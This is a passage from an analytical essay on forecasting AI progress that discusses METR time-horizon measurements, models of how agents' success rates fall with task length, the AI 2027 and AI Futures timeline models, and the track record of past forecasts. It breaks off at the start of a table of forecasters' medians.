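Research also involves deciding what to try and whether a result is any good. In one judgement task reported by Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Earlier, METR (2026) had tested Claude Opus 5.5 with a dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, and a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

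Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, according to Newsroom America. The bar is evidently lower than the level at which models would be useful to METR. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

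In a similar test in November, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test is a useful check on the index because it shows that top-scoring models can still fall short on real work. But because every model failed, the result doesn't show how far short each one fell or whether the best are getting closer to the standard.

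Extrapolation from tests may be weakest for work that requires judgement. Reinforcement learning depends on reliable grading, so it is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to show. If a job consists mostly of checkable work but also requires some judgement, the need for judgement could delay automation until long after the test horizon exceeds the length of the whole job.

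### A delay or a slower trend

A constant gap only delays a forecast, by one doubling time for each factor of two. A gap of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or almost three years at a doubling time of seven months. If the gap is a factor of 3.3, the delay is only about six months at the 3.6-month doubling time.

A widening gap changes the slope, so the delay gets longer the further ahead one looks. Naam argues that this is happening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. Fitting the March success rates in the same way as the October ones gives a mixed picture:

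| OpenAI's agents on real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's argument looks strong at the 80% success level. At 50%, real work has progressed only somewhat more slowly than METR's tests, and faster than METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months. The results differ because the October curve is flatter, with success rising more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. It would be odd for ability to change this way, and a change in what researchers delegate, or a steady share of impossible requests, could produce the same flattening. The 80% horizons also lie well outside the range of success rates used here.

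These readings give considerably different forecasts for one-month tasks, or 167 hours of work. At a 50% success rate and a 3.6-month doubling time, the test horizon would grow from 40 hours to 167 in about 7 months. The real-work horizon, starting from 2.2 hours, would take 22 months at the same pace, a 15-month lag that would stay the same for longer tasks. If the real-work horizon doubled every five months instead, it would take 31 months, a 24-month lag that would grow by 1.4 months with each further doubling of task length.

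The evidence for a gap of at least severalfold is good, since the company figures, the stricter graders and Epoch's test all support it. The evidence that the gap is widening comes from one company over seven months and depends on the success rate chosen. METR's comparisons of messier tasks and of other fields mostly favour a constant gap, but they are older and use tasks much tidier than a researcher's daily work. A forecaster should therefore allow for a delay of roughly 6 to 19 months at the current pace and give some weight to a slower trend on real work. OpenAI could narrow this range by keeping a fixed sample of its researchers' past requests, timing people on some of them, and giving the same sample to each new model.

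## How is a task length turned into a claim about autonomous agency?

Even a horizon measured on real work is only a task length and a success rate. To claim that an AI can do a programmer's job on its own, a forecaster has to say how long the tasks must be, how often the AI must succeed at them, and why that length and success rate would be enough. Published thresholds for task length range from a few days to ten years.

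### How success falls off with length

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. For every minute a person would need, the agent runs the same risk of failing for good. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope:

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*₅₀)

Here *t* is the task's human time and the 50% horizon *h*₅₀ is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

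*h*ₚ = *h*₅₀ · log₂(1/*p*)

Under Ord's rule, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of steps, where failing any one step means failing the task. The rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

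Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life rule predicts. Kwa and colleagues found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas the rule implies about three times. Ord compared only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and thought the difference from the prediction was within the noise. METR's human contractors depart from the rule more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, their success rate would fall below 1% at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, but it was still above 20%.

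One possible reason is that people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. But recovery doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve. If an agent catches nine in ten of the mistakes that would otherwise make it fail, whenever they happen, its risk of failure per minute falls to a tenth. All its horizons grow tenfold, so the 80% horizon is still about a third of the 50% horizon. The shape changes only if the risk per minute falls as the work goes on, perhaps because the agent has written tests that catch later mistakes.

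In February 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably does fall. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*₅₀)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is the half-life rule again, and with *k* below 1 the risk falls with time. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The value hardly changed from one generation of models to the next. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the three curves give these results:

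| | Half-life | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |

Ord reports that on the actual data, the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's value, and that the logistic curve fits slightly better. He still mildly prefers the Weibull and calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. More testing at that level would be of limited help, because if 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98% and every 99% horizon comes out as zero. Near the length of the longest tasks in the collection, even the 50% horizon depends on how the curve is fitted. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the regularisation mistake lowered recent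 models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce a *k* below 1, so such a value can't be taken as evidence that agents recover from mistakes. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have one of 16 hours, with a constant risk of failure within each task. The agent would succeed at 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour ones, whereas a single half-life fitted to the first figure would predict 4% for the second. The risk seems to fall only because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2025.

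Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within every task, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Two successes would be less likely than one at double the length if the risk falls during a task, and more likely if it rises. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which two successes were clearly less likely. For five frontier models on the original tasks they were clearly more likely, though on the newer tasks the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The risk may therefore rise during a task, or human time may be a loose measure of difficulty. Telling these apart would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

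Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that requiring four successes out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the factor would be four. An agent that has done a particular task once is more likely to do it again than its average success rate suggests. An employer can therefore get some reliability by choosing tasks the agent has already completed, without waiting for a better model.

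### Is 50% good enough?

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators wrote that the model had broken it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. Marcus regards unreliability as the main problem with generative AI, and a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't measure it.

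METR uses 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate, and it answers the objection by arguing that the level hardly affects the trend. The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate, and METR expects the same at higher levels. This might be because, under the half-life rule, halving the risk per minute doubles every horizon at once. Requiring more reliability would then only delay a forecast. Under the three curves above, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 1.6 to 2.7 doublings, or 6 to 10 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. The 99% horizon trails by 6 to 10 doublings, or about two to three years at that pace and four to six at the older pace of seven months.

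This answers Marcus's objection for success rates up to 80%. Nobody has measured whether the 99% horizon grows in parallel with the others, and on real tasks at OpenAI the 80% horizon seemed to grow much more slowly than the 50% one. The objection also matters more for some uses than for others. One of Marcus's readers wrote that a 50% success rate is transformative for a developer who reviews everything and throws away the failures, but disastrous for a company whose agent sends its output straight to customers.

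Whether delegating a task to an agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it succeeds. If a task takes a person *T* hours, checking the agent's attempt takes *c* hours, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then delegating the task and redoing the failures takes the person *c* + (1 − *p*)·*T* hours on average. Delegating therefore saves time when *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. For an eight-hour task, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces the person's average time to five hours if checking takes one hour, but saves no time if checking takes four.

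An agent with a 50% success rate can therefore be very valuable, but someone still has to check its work. To work alone, it must succeed often enough without that check for the employer to accept the failures that nobody catches.

### How long is long enough?

Forecasters have attached these lengths to their milestones:

| Milestone | Length of task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's one-month AI | 167 hours | 50% |
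| Superhuman coder, Nikola Jurkovic (*AI 2027*) | 1.5 months, about 250 hours | 80% |
| Superhuman coder, Eli Lifland (*AI 2027*) | 10 years, about 20,000 hours | 80% |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | "a few days" | not stated |

The hours for *AI 2027* are based on METR's month of 167 working hours. Jurkovic and Lifland forecast the same milestone with the same data, but their thresholds differ 80-fold. That gap is 6.3 doublings, which would take nearly two years at the fastest recent pace and almost four at the old one.

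Lifland chose such a long threshold to allow for what METR's tasks leave out, such as messy instructions and unfamiliar code. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) is similarly cautious about short thresholds, and treats METR's as a stage on the way to full automation of AI research. Greenblatt thought that an 80% success rate on one-month tasks by the start of 2028 was unlikely, and that even then AI would probably not go on to automate AI research fully within the time required.

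OpenAI's research intern is the least demanding milestone. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and it leaves people to choose the task and steer the work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would need more independence, by March 2028.

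### The *AI 2027* timelines model

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, horizon extension, starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling time and 40% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The model finds the date when the horizon reaches a threshold, adds a few months for costs to fall, and then shortens the total time to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Running the model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs produces a probability distribution over arrival dates.

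Leaving out the last two adjustments, the central values give the following waits:

| Doubling time | Until 1.5 months | Until 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 29 months | 37 months |

Jurkovic and Lifland disagree about the threshold, and with a constant doubling time the trend reaches their two thresholds 28 months apart. The gap falls to eight months if the doubling time shrinks, because the curve is by then close to the point where it reaches infinity, 45 months after the start.

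In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) mainly criticizes the date at which the modeled horizon becomes infinite. That date depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doubling times shrink, not on the starting horizon or the threshold. An AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass a threshold of a trillion years on nearly the same schedule. A Reddit user had tried a similar change in the published code, replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date in the simulations was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

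A curve with this property could still be a fair approximation over a few years, as titotal grants, but it would need good evidence. The forecasters had entered both the 10% and the starting horizon as fixed numbers with no uncertainty, although few inputs affect the result more than the 10%. One of their arguments for a shrinking doubling time was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this tends to imply slower growth, because the early models were older than their release dates suggest. Another argument was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes about half as much new skill as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which learn from examples. Tutorials for a week's work are easy to find, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience.

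Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, accepted several of its points and dropped the argument about release delays. A revised version of the model treated the rate of shrinkage as uncertain, which lengthened his timeline noticeably but not greatly. He still gave 2027 a substantial probability. The forecasters defended the model as the least bad one available, and argued that publishing it lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. They still held that growth must become superexponential at some point for AI to match people at tasks of every length.

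That defence gives a reason to expect some curve that bends upwards, but not for 10% in particular, and titotal's criticism on this point seems right.

The forecasters preferred the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It predicts when AI will reach the maximum score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses, then adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and a real engineer's work. The results depend heavily on who estimates the gaps. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting firm FutureSearch lists medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for three of its own forecasters, with 80% ranges that extend to 2044 or past 2050. Lifland's overall median, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030.

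A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so new gaps keep appearing after AI closes the old ones. The reply was that nobody could have mistaken success on most earlier benchmarks for something close to a superhuman coder, although people did once think chess required general intelligence.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

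In December 2025 the same group published the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. It simulates a loop in which people and AI agents write code, use it to run experiments on a limited supply of chips, and improve the software. Better software raises effective compute (computing power multiplied by efficiency), which lets AI do a larger share of the coding. A second phase adds research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

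AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the model's first milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't refer to task length. In the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

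The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. By August 2026 it saw huge weaknesses in this method. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about how much the horizon trend would bend upwards. The group therefore added two more ways to estimate the requirement. One extrapolates the leading developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the group trusts most of the three, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers.

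A simplified version of the uplift method has only three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model extends the uplift minus 1:

wait = *D* · log₂((*U*_AC − 1) / (*U*_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift *U*_now of 2, a doubling time *D* of five months, and an uplift *U*_AC of 20 at the milestone. With these values, the milestone is 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, away, which gives May 2028. Raising *U*_AC from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Disagreement about the endpoint is therefore a much smaller problem than an 80-fold disagreement about horizons.

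The starting value for uplift is a bigger problem. If uplift is 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the wait is 13 months. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have favoured its existing views.

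METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger revision on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimates of a twofold speed-up, 80% of it due to AI, that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Without AI, Anthropic would be at about 1.2 times its old pace, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large in November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

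They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
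| Extending self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group concluded that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The last row needs the most care. Filtering a model's runs makes sense if one of the surviving runs describes the world, but this observation was so unlikely under the model that the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. The other rows depend heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so errors in that evidence could affect them all. The same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 instead of 1.7 if the speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range. The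 blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Kwa's eight parameters

METR's Thomas Kwa wanted a model that people could understand and that didn't rely on horizons at all. He pointed out that a single parameter of the AI Futures Model, which determines how strongly horizon growth bends upwards, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and two equations:

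d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α · *C*^ζ · *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ(*v* · (ln(*C* · *S*) − ln *E*))

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, as in the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute.

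The term 1/(1 − *f*) comes from assuming that people do only the tasks AI can't, and that AI never takes longer on its tasks than people take on theirs. When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, which effectively doubles labour. When AI can do 99%, labour is effectively multiplied by 100. But research also needs chips, so in the model research speeds up much less than labour grows. With α at around 0.2, about the middle of Kwa's range, 100 times the labour yields about 2.5 times the research output.

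In the second equation, automation follows an S-curve in effective compute, *C* · *S*. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how fast automation rises beyond that point. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, and that 1/*v* was between 1.5 and 4.2.

A rough calculation by hand comes close to the full model's median of 2032. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which adds 2.56 to its natural logarithm. Going from 50% to 99% automation raises the log-odds by 4.6. With 1/*v* at 2.8, this takes 4.6 × 2.8 / 2.56, or five years, which gives the beginning of 2031. Starting from 25% takes just over six years, which gives early 2032. In the full model, automation also speeds up software progress, and compute growth slows after 2029.

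By the same calculation, the wait starting from 50% is 2.7 years if 1/*v* is 1.5 and 7.5 years if it is 4.2. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, *v* and β change the date most, and the other parameters have modest effects. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034, so a date after 2036 would need both parameters to be unfavourable.

Kwa assumes that automation approaches 100% without reaching it, that growth can't run away by itself, and that superhuman research taste brings no extra gain, all of which delay the predicted date. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. On the LessWrong version of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a commenter found the model implausibly confident of 99% automation before 2040 and doubted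 that measurements of uplift are much more precise than measurements of horizons. Past data can't settle this, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The threshold problem remains in this model too. A forecaster has to say how much more capable an AI must be to do the next tenth of a job, rather than how many hours of work equal a job. Kwa calls this one of the two key uncertainties, and his values for it are educated guesses. He suggests estimating it from repeated uplift studies, or by giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

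### What a horizon leaves out

An unsupervised employee chooses what to work on, judges whether a result is good without outside feedback, learns on the job and works with other people. METR's tasks barely test these abilities. How high the threshold should be depends largely on whether a long horizon implies them.

Long tasks arguably already require most of the abilities involved in autonomous agency. Nobody can write instructions for every hour of a month-long project, so the agent has to set intermediate goals, notice when one has stopped making sense and decide when a part is good enough. Kwa and colleagues saw agents become much better at adapting to their mistakes as horizons grew. Judgement may also be improving. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

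One objection to inferring autonomy from task length is that METR's tasks give the agent a goal and have it work alone, whereas most projects that last months involve other people. Managing a team of agents adds other difficulties, among which FutureSearch mentions deciding which approach to start with, which agent does which part and how to combine the parts. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

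It is harder to tell how well task length captures learning on the job. In METR's tests, an agent can't carry anything from one attempt to the next, and the human times are those of a newcomer. A person who spends a month on an unfamiliar system spends part of it learning, but a model may finish the same task without learning anything because it already knew the programming language and the usual solutions. Prior knowledge should be a weaker substitute for learning on a ten-year task, where much of what the person learns isn't written down anywhere. This would justify a threshold closer to Lifland's than to Jurkovic's, but it is a guess, since there are no ten-year tasks to test.

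Greenblatt says agents are best at software work that is easy to verify and needs few new ideas. If that is right, horizons could grow very long on such work without being much evidence of how well agents can do the rest of a job. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several explanations of this kind on METR's data and found little or no support for any. The author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, but also takes it as moderate evidence that simple, measurable properties of tasks don't explain what agents are good at.

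OpenAI's records of its own research give limited evidence about the missing parts. The company sorted its agents' output by phase of research, starting with deciding what to work on. From January to August 2026, agents wrote more in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The small fraction doesn't show that agents plan badly, because planning takes far fewer tokens than writing code and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

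Measures of uplift include these abilities indirectly, because having to make every decision limits how much an engineer can speed up. But they can still overstate how independently AI works. Kokotajlo's central value for an Automated Coder is a 20-fold uplift, which under the formula in Kwa's model requires AI to do 95% of the work. The remaining 5% could be the decisions about what to build and whether the result is any good.

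## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, because none of them has come due. Shorter-range forecasts of time horizons, test scores and the speed of research have been checked against results. Most of the recent errors were underestimates of AI's test scores. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and its forecasters have since moved their dates later and then earlier again.

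### What a track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Modellers also use "calibrate" to mean adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known figures. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calibrates the AI Futures Model in this second sense, by matching it to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding today and how fast that speedup is growing. A model can match today's figures exactly and still give badly calibrated probabilities for 2028.

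Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% chance, anywhere from five to nine of them could easily happen. An overconfident forecaster whose "70%" events happen only half the time would also get a result in that range more often than not.

Related forecasts carry even less information. If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, the forecasts are worth about

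*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Forecasts of AI are closely related, because a trend that steepens makes forecasts of horizons, index scores and coding speed too low all at once. The forecasters also influence each other. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about an AI takeover as a small world, and several of them shortened their timelines within days of METR's November report on Anthropic. If that report is wrong, they will probably all turn out wrong together.

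Some warnings can't count towards calibration because they give no numerical probability. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or an overthrown government within six months. If neither happens, his statement may still have been reasonable.

Nguyen and Fithian could test their curves against thousands of outcomes using proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score for stating the probabilities they believe. A forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive can be scored against only one outcome.

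### Backtesting the trend line

A backtest applies a forecasting rule from a past date and compares the result with what happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The best horizon a year later should have been 59 × 2^(12/7) minutes, or about 3.2 hours, with a doubling time of seven months, and 59 × 2^(12/4) minutes, or about 7.9 hours, with a doubling time of four months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

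The seven-month prediction was below the entire interval, and the four-month prediction was inside it. They were 1.9 and 0.6 doublings below the central estimate, respectively.

The four-month figure partly reflects hindsight, since METR published it in January 2026. But faster estimates existed in March 2025. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) relayed one from *Nature*, in which the horizon had doubled every three months during 2024. Using that rate would have given a prediction of about 16 hours, closer than either of the other two.

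This backtest mixes two task sets, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the revised set from its January update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the revised set is 60 minutes, and starting from that figure barely changes the predictions. The table repeats the calculation from 60 minutes for later models, except that the 80% horizon starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original 15 minutes.

| Model and time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | Estimate |
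|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 months | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 14 months | 4 hours | 11 hours | at least 16 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 14 months, 80% horizon | 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 3.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 19 months | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about 40 hours, on newer tasks |

The 80% horizon is probably the best test, because METR's collection covers tasks of that length well. The 3.1-hour figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and implies a doubling time of 3.9 months. Naam gives four hours for the same model, which implies 3.5 months.

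The result also depends on the start and end dates chosen. Starting from o3 in April 2025, with its revised horizon of 121 minutes, the seven-month line predicts about 5.4 hours for February 2026, just inside METR's interval. On 20 April 2026 the best 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours, and a backtest on that day would have given a doubling time of 5.4 months. After METR added Mythos Preview to its chart eighteen days later, the same backtest would have given 3.9 months.

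Even so, the seven-month line has been too low in every row of the table. METR's first forecast for month-long tasks, which Infobae gives as late 2028 to early 2031, now looks too late. If the best horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach 167 hours, a working month, by about the end of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

A later post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated in early 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning began to take up a sizeable share of companies' compute. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The slowdown has therefore not appeared yet, though the forecast has another year to run.

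### Cotra's forecast and its revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of December.

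Cotra relied more on Opus 4.6's results for individual tasks than on its new 12-hour estimate, which Cotra did not take literally. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra found it implausible that after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

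The January forecast may have been better than Cotra thought in March. The best models this autumn reportedly reach about 40 hours. That is well below 100 hours and at the January forecast's 80th percentile, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five. The figure comes from newer tasks and the year isn't over, but if the final measurement falls between 40 and 100 hours, the January forecast will have been too low and the March correction too high.

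The January range was also too narrow. Cotra gave a 60% chance to a range of 15 to 40 hours, which spans 1.4 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 alone spanned 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a 60% interval of about 1.6 doublings if measurement errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate of progress exactly would therefore need a wider range than Cotra's to predict the measured horizon with 60% confidence.

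### Greenblatt's two surprises

Ryan Greenblatt overestimated AI progress in 2025 and lengthened his timelines that August, after GPT-5 came out. He then underestimated how much AI would speed up progress in 2026. He expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi, whereas METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at about two times.

The second miss is less certain than the first because the low end of METR's range, 1.3, is the top of Greenblatt's, and because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. But many others were surprised too. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's risk report in August, about two months before the date of METR's estimate, said the company had not reached its own threshold for acceleration.

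Lengthening the forecast after a slow year made the next error larger. Such a change is reasonable if slow progress tends to continue, but one year of data on a noisy trend justifies only a small revision. The year 2025 looked slow mainly to people who had expected a sharp acceleration, and Greenblatt himself thought progress on software tasks had at least kept up with its historical rate.

### *AI 2027* against events

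*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it contains many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared these with events by calculating a pace of progress. If a measure took ten months to reach the level the scenario predicted it would reach in six and a half, its pace is 65%.

Their overall result was about 65% for the quantitative predictions, and they judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider this a worse indicator. By July they had raised their overall estimate to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the change may come from the choice of predictions, since the August version left out those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025.

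Time horizons offer a rough check that doesn't depend on the authors' grading. In the scenario, the 80% horizon grows from 15 minutes to four hours, or four doublings, in about ten months. The measured horizon doubled 3.6 times in about 14 months. That is 65% of the predicted pace, or about 70% using Naam's four-hour figure for Mythos Preview.

In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the scenario had been very accurate about early 2026, in the section titled "Coding Automation", but less accurate about mid-2026. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies had not secured their models as well as the scenario assumed. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which barely changed in the survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen to measure it.

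Naam judges the forecast much more harshly. By his comparison, AI on the scenario's path would now complete tasks that take people months. Those tasks are more than 100 times as long as the ones agents complete with 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google. But the scenario used METR-style tasks, and its authors had said that these might differ greatly from real work. Naam's figure therefore includes both the forecast's error and the difference between METR-style tasks and real work.

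Lifland and colleagues reversed their assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research within three months. In August, they rated this speed-up as further behind the scenario than any other measure of AI progress, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was when the scenario began. In November, after METR's report, they put it five months ahead of the scenario. Test scores can be behind schedule while research speeds up faster than predicted. But nobody measures the speed-up directly, and such a large reversal reflects the uncertainty of the estimates as much as it reflects AI progress.

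### How the authors moved their dates

Newspapers often treated *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a January 2026 reply in which the authors said they had never been confident of this. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. Over 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their timelines later, but in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier.

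| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
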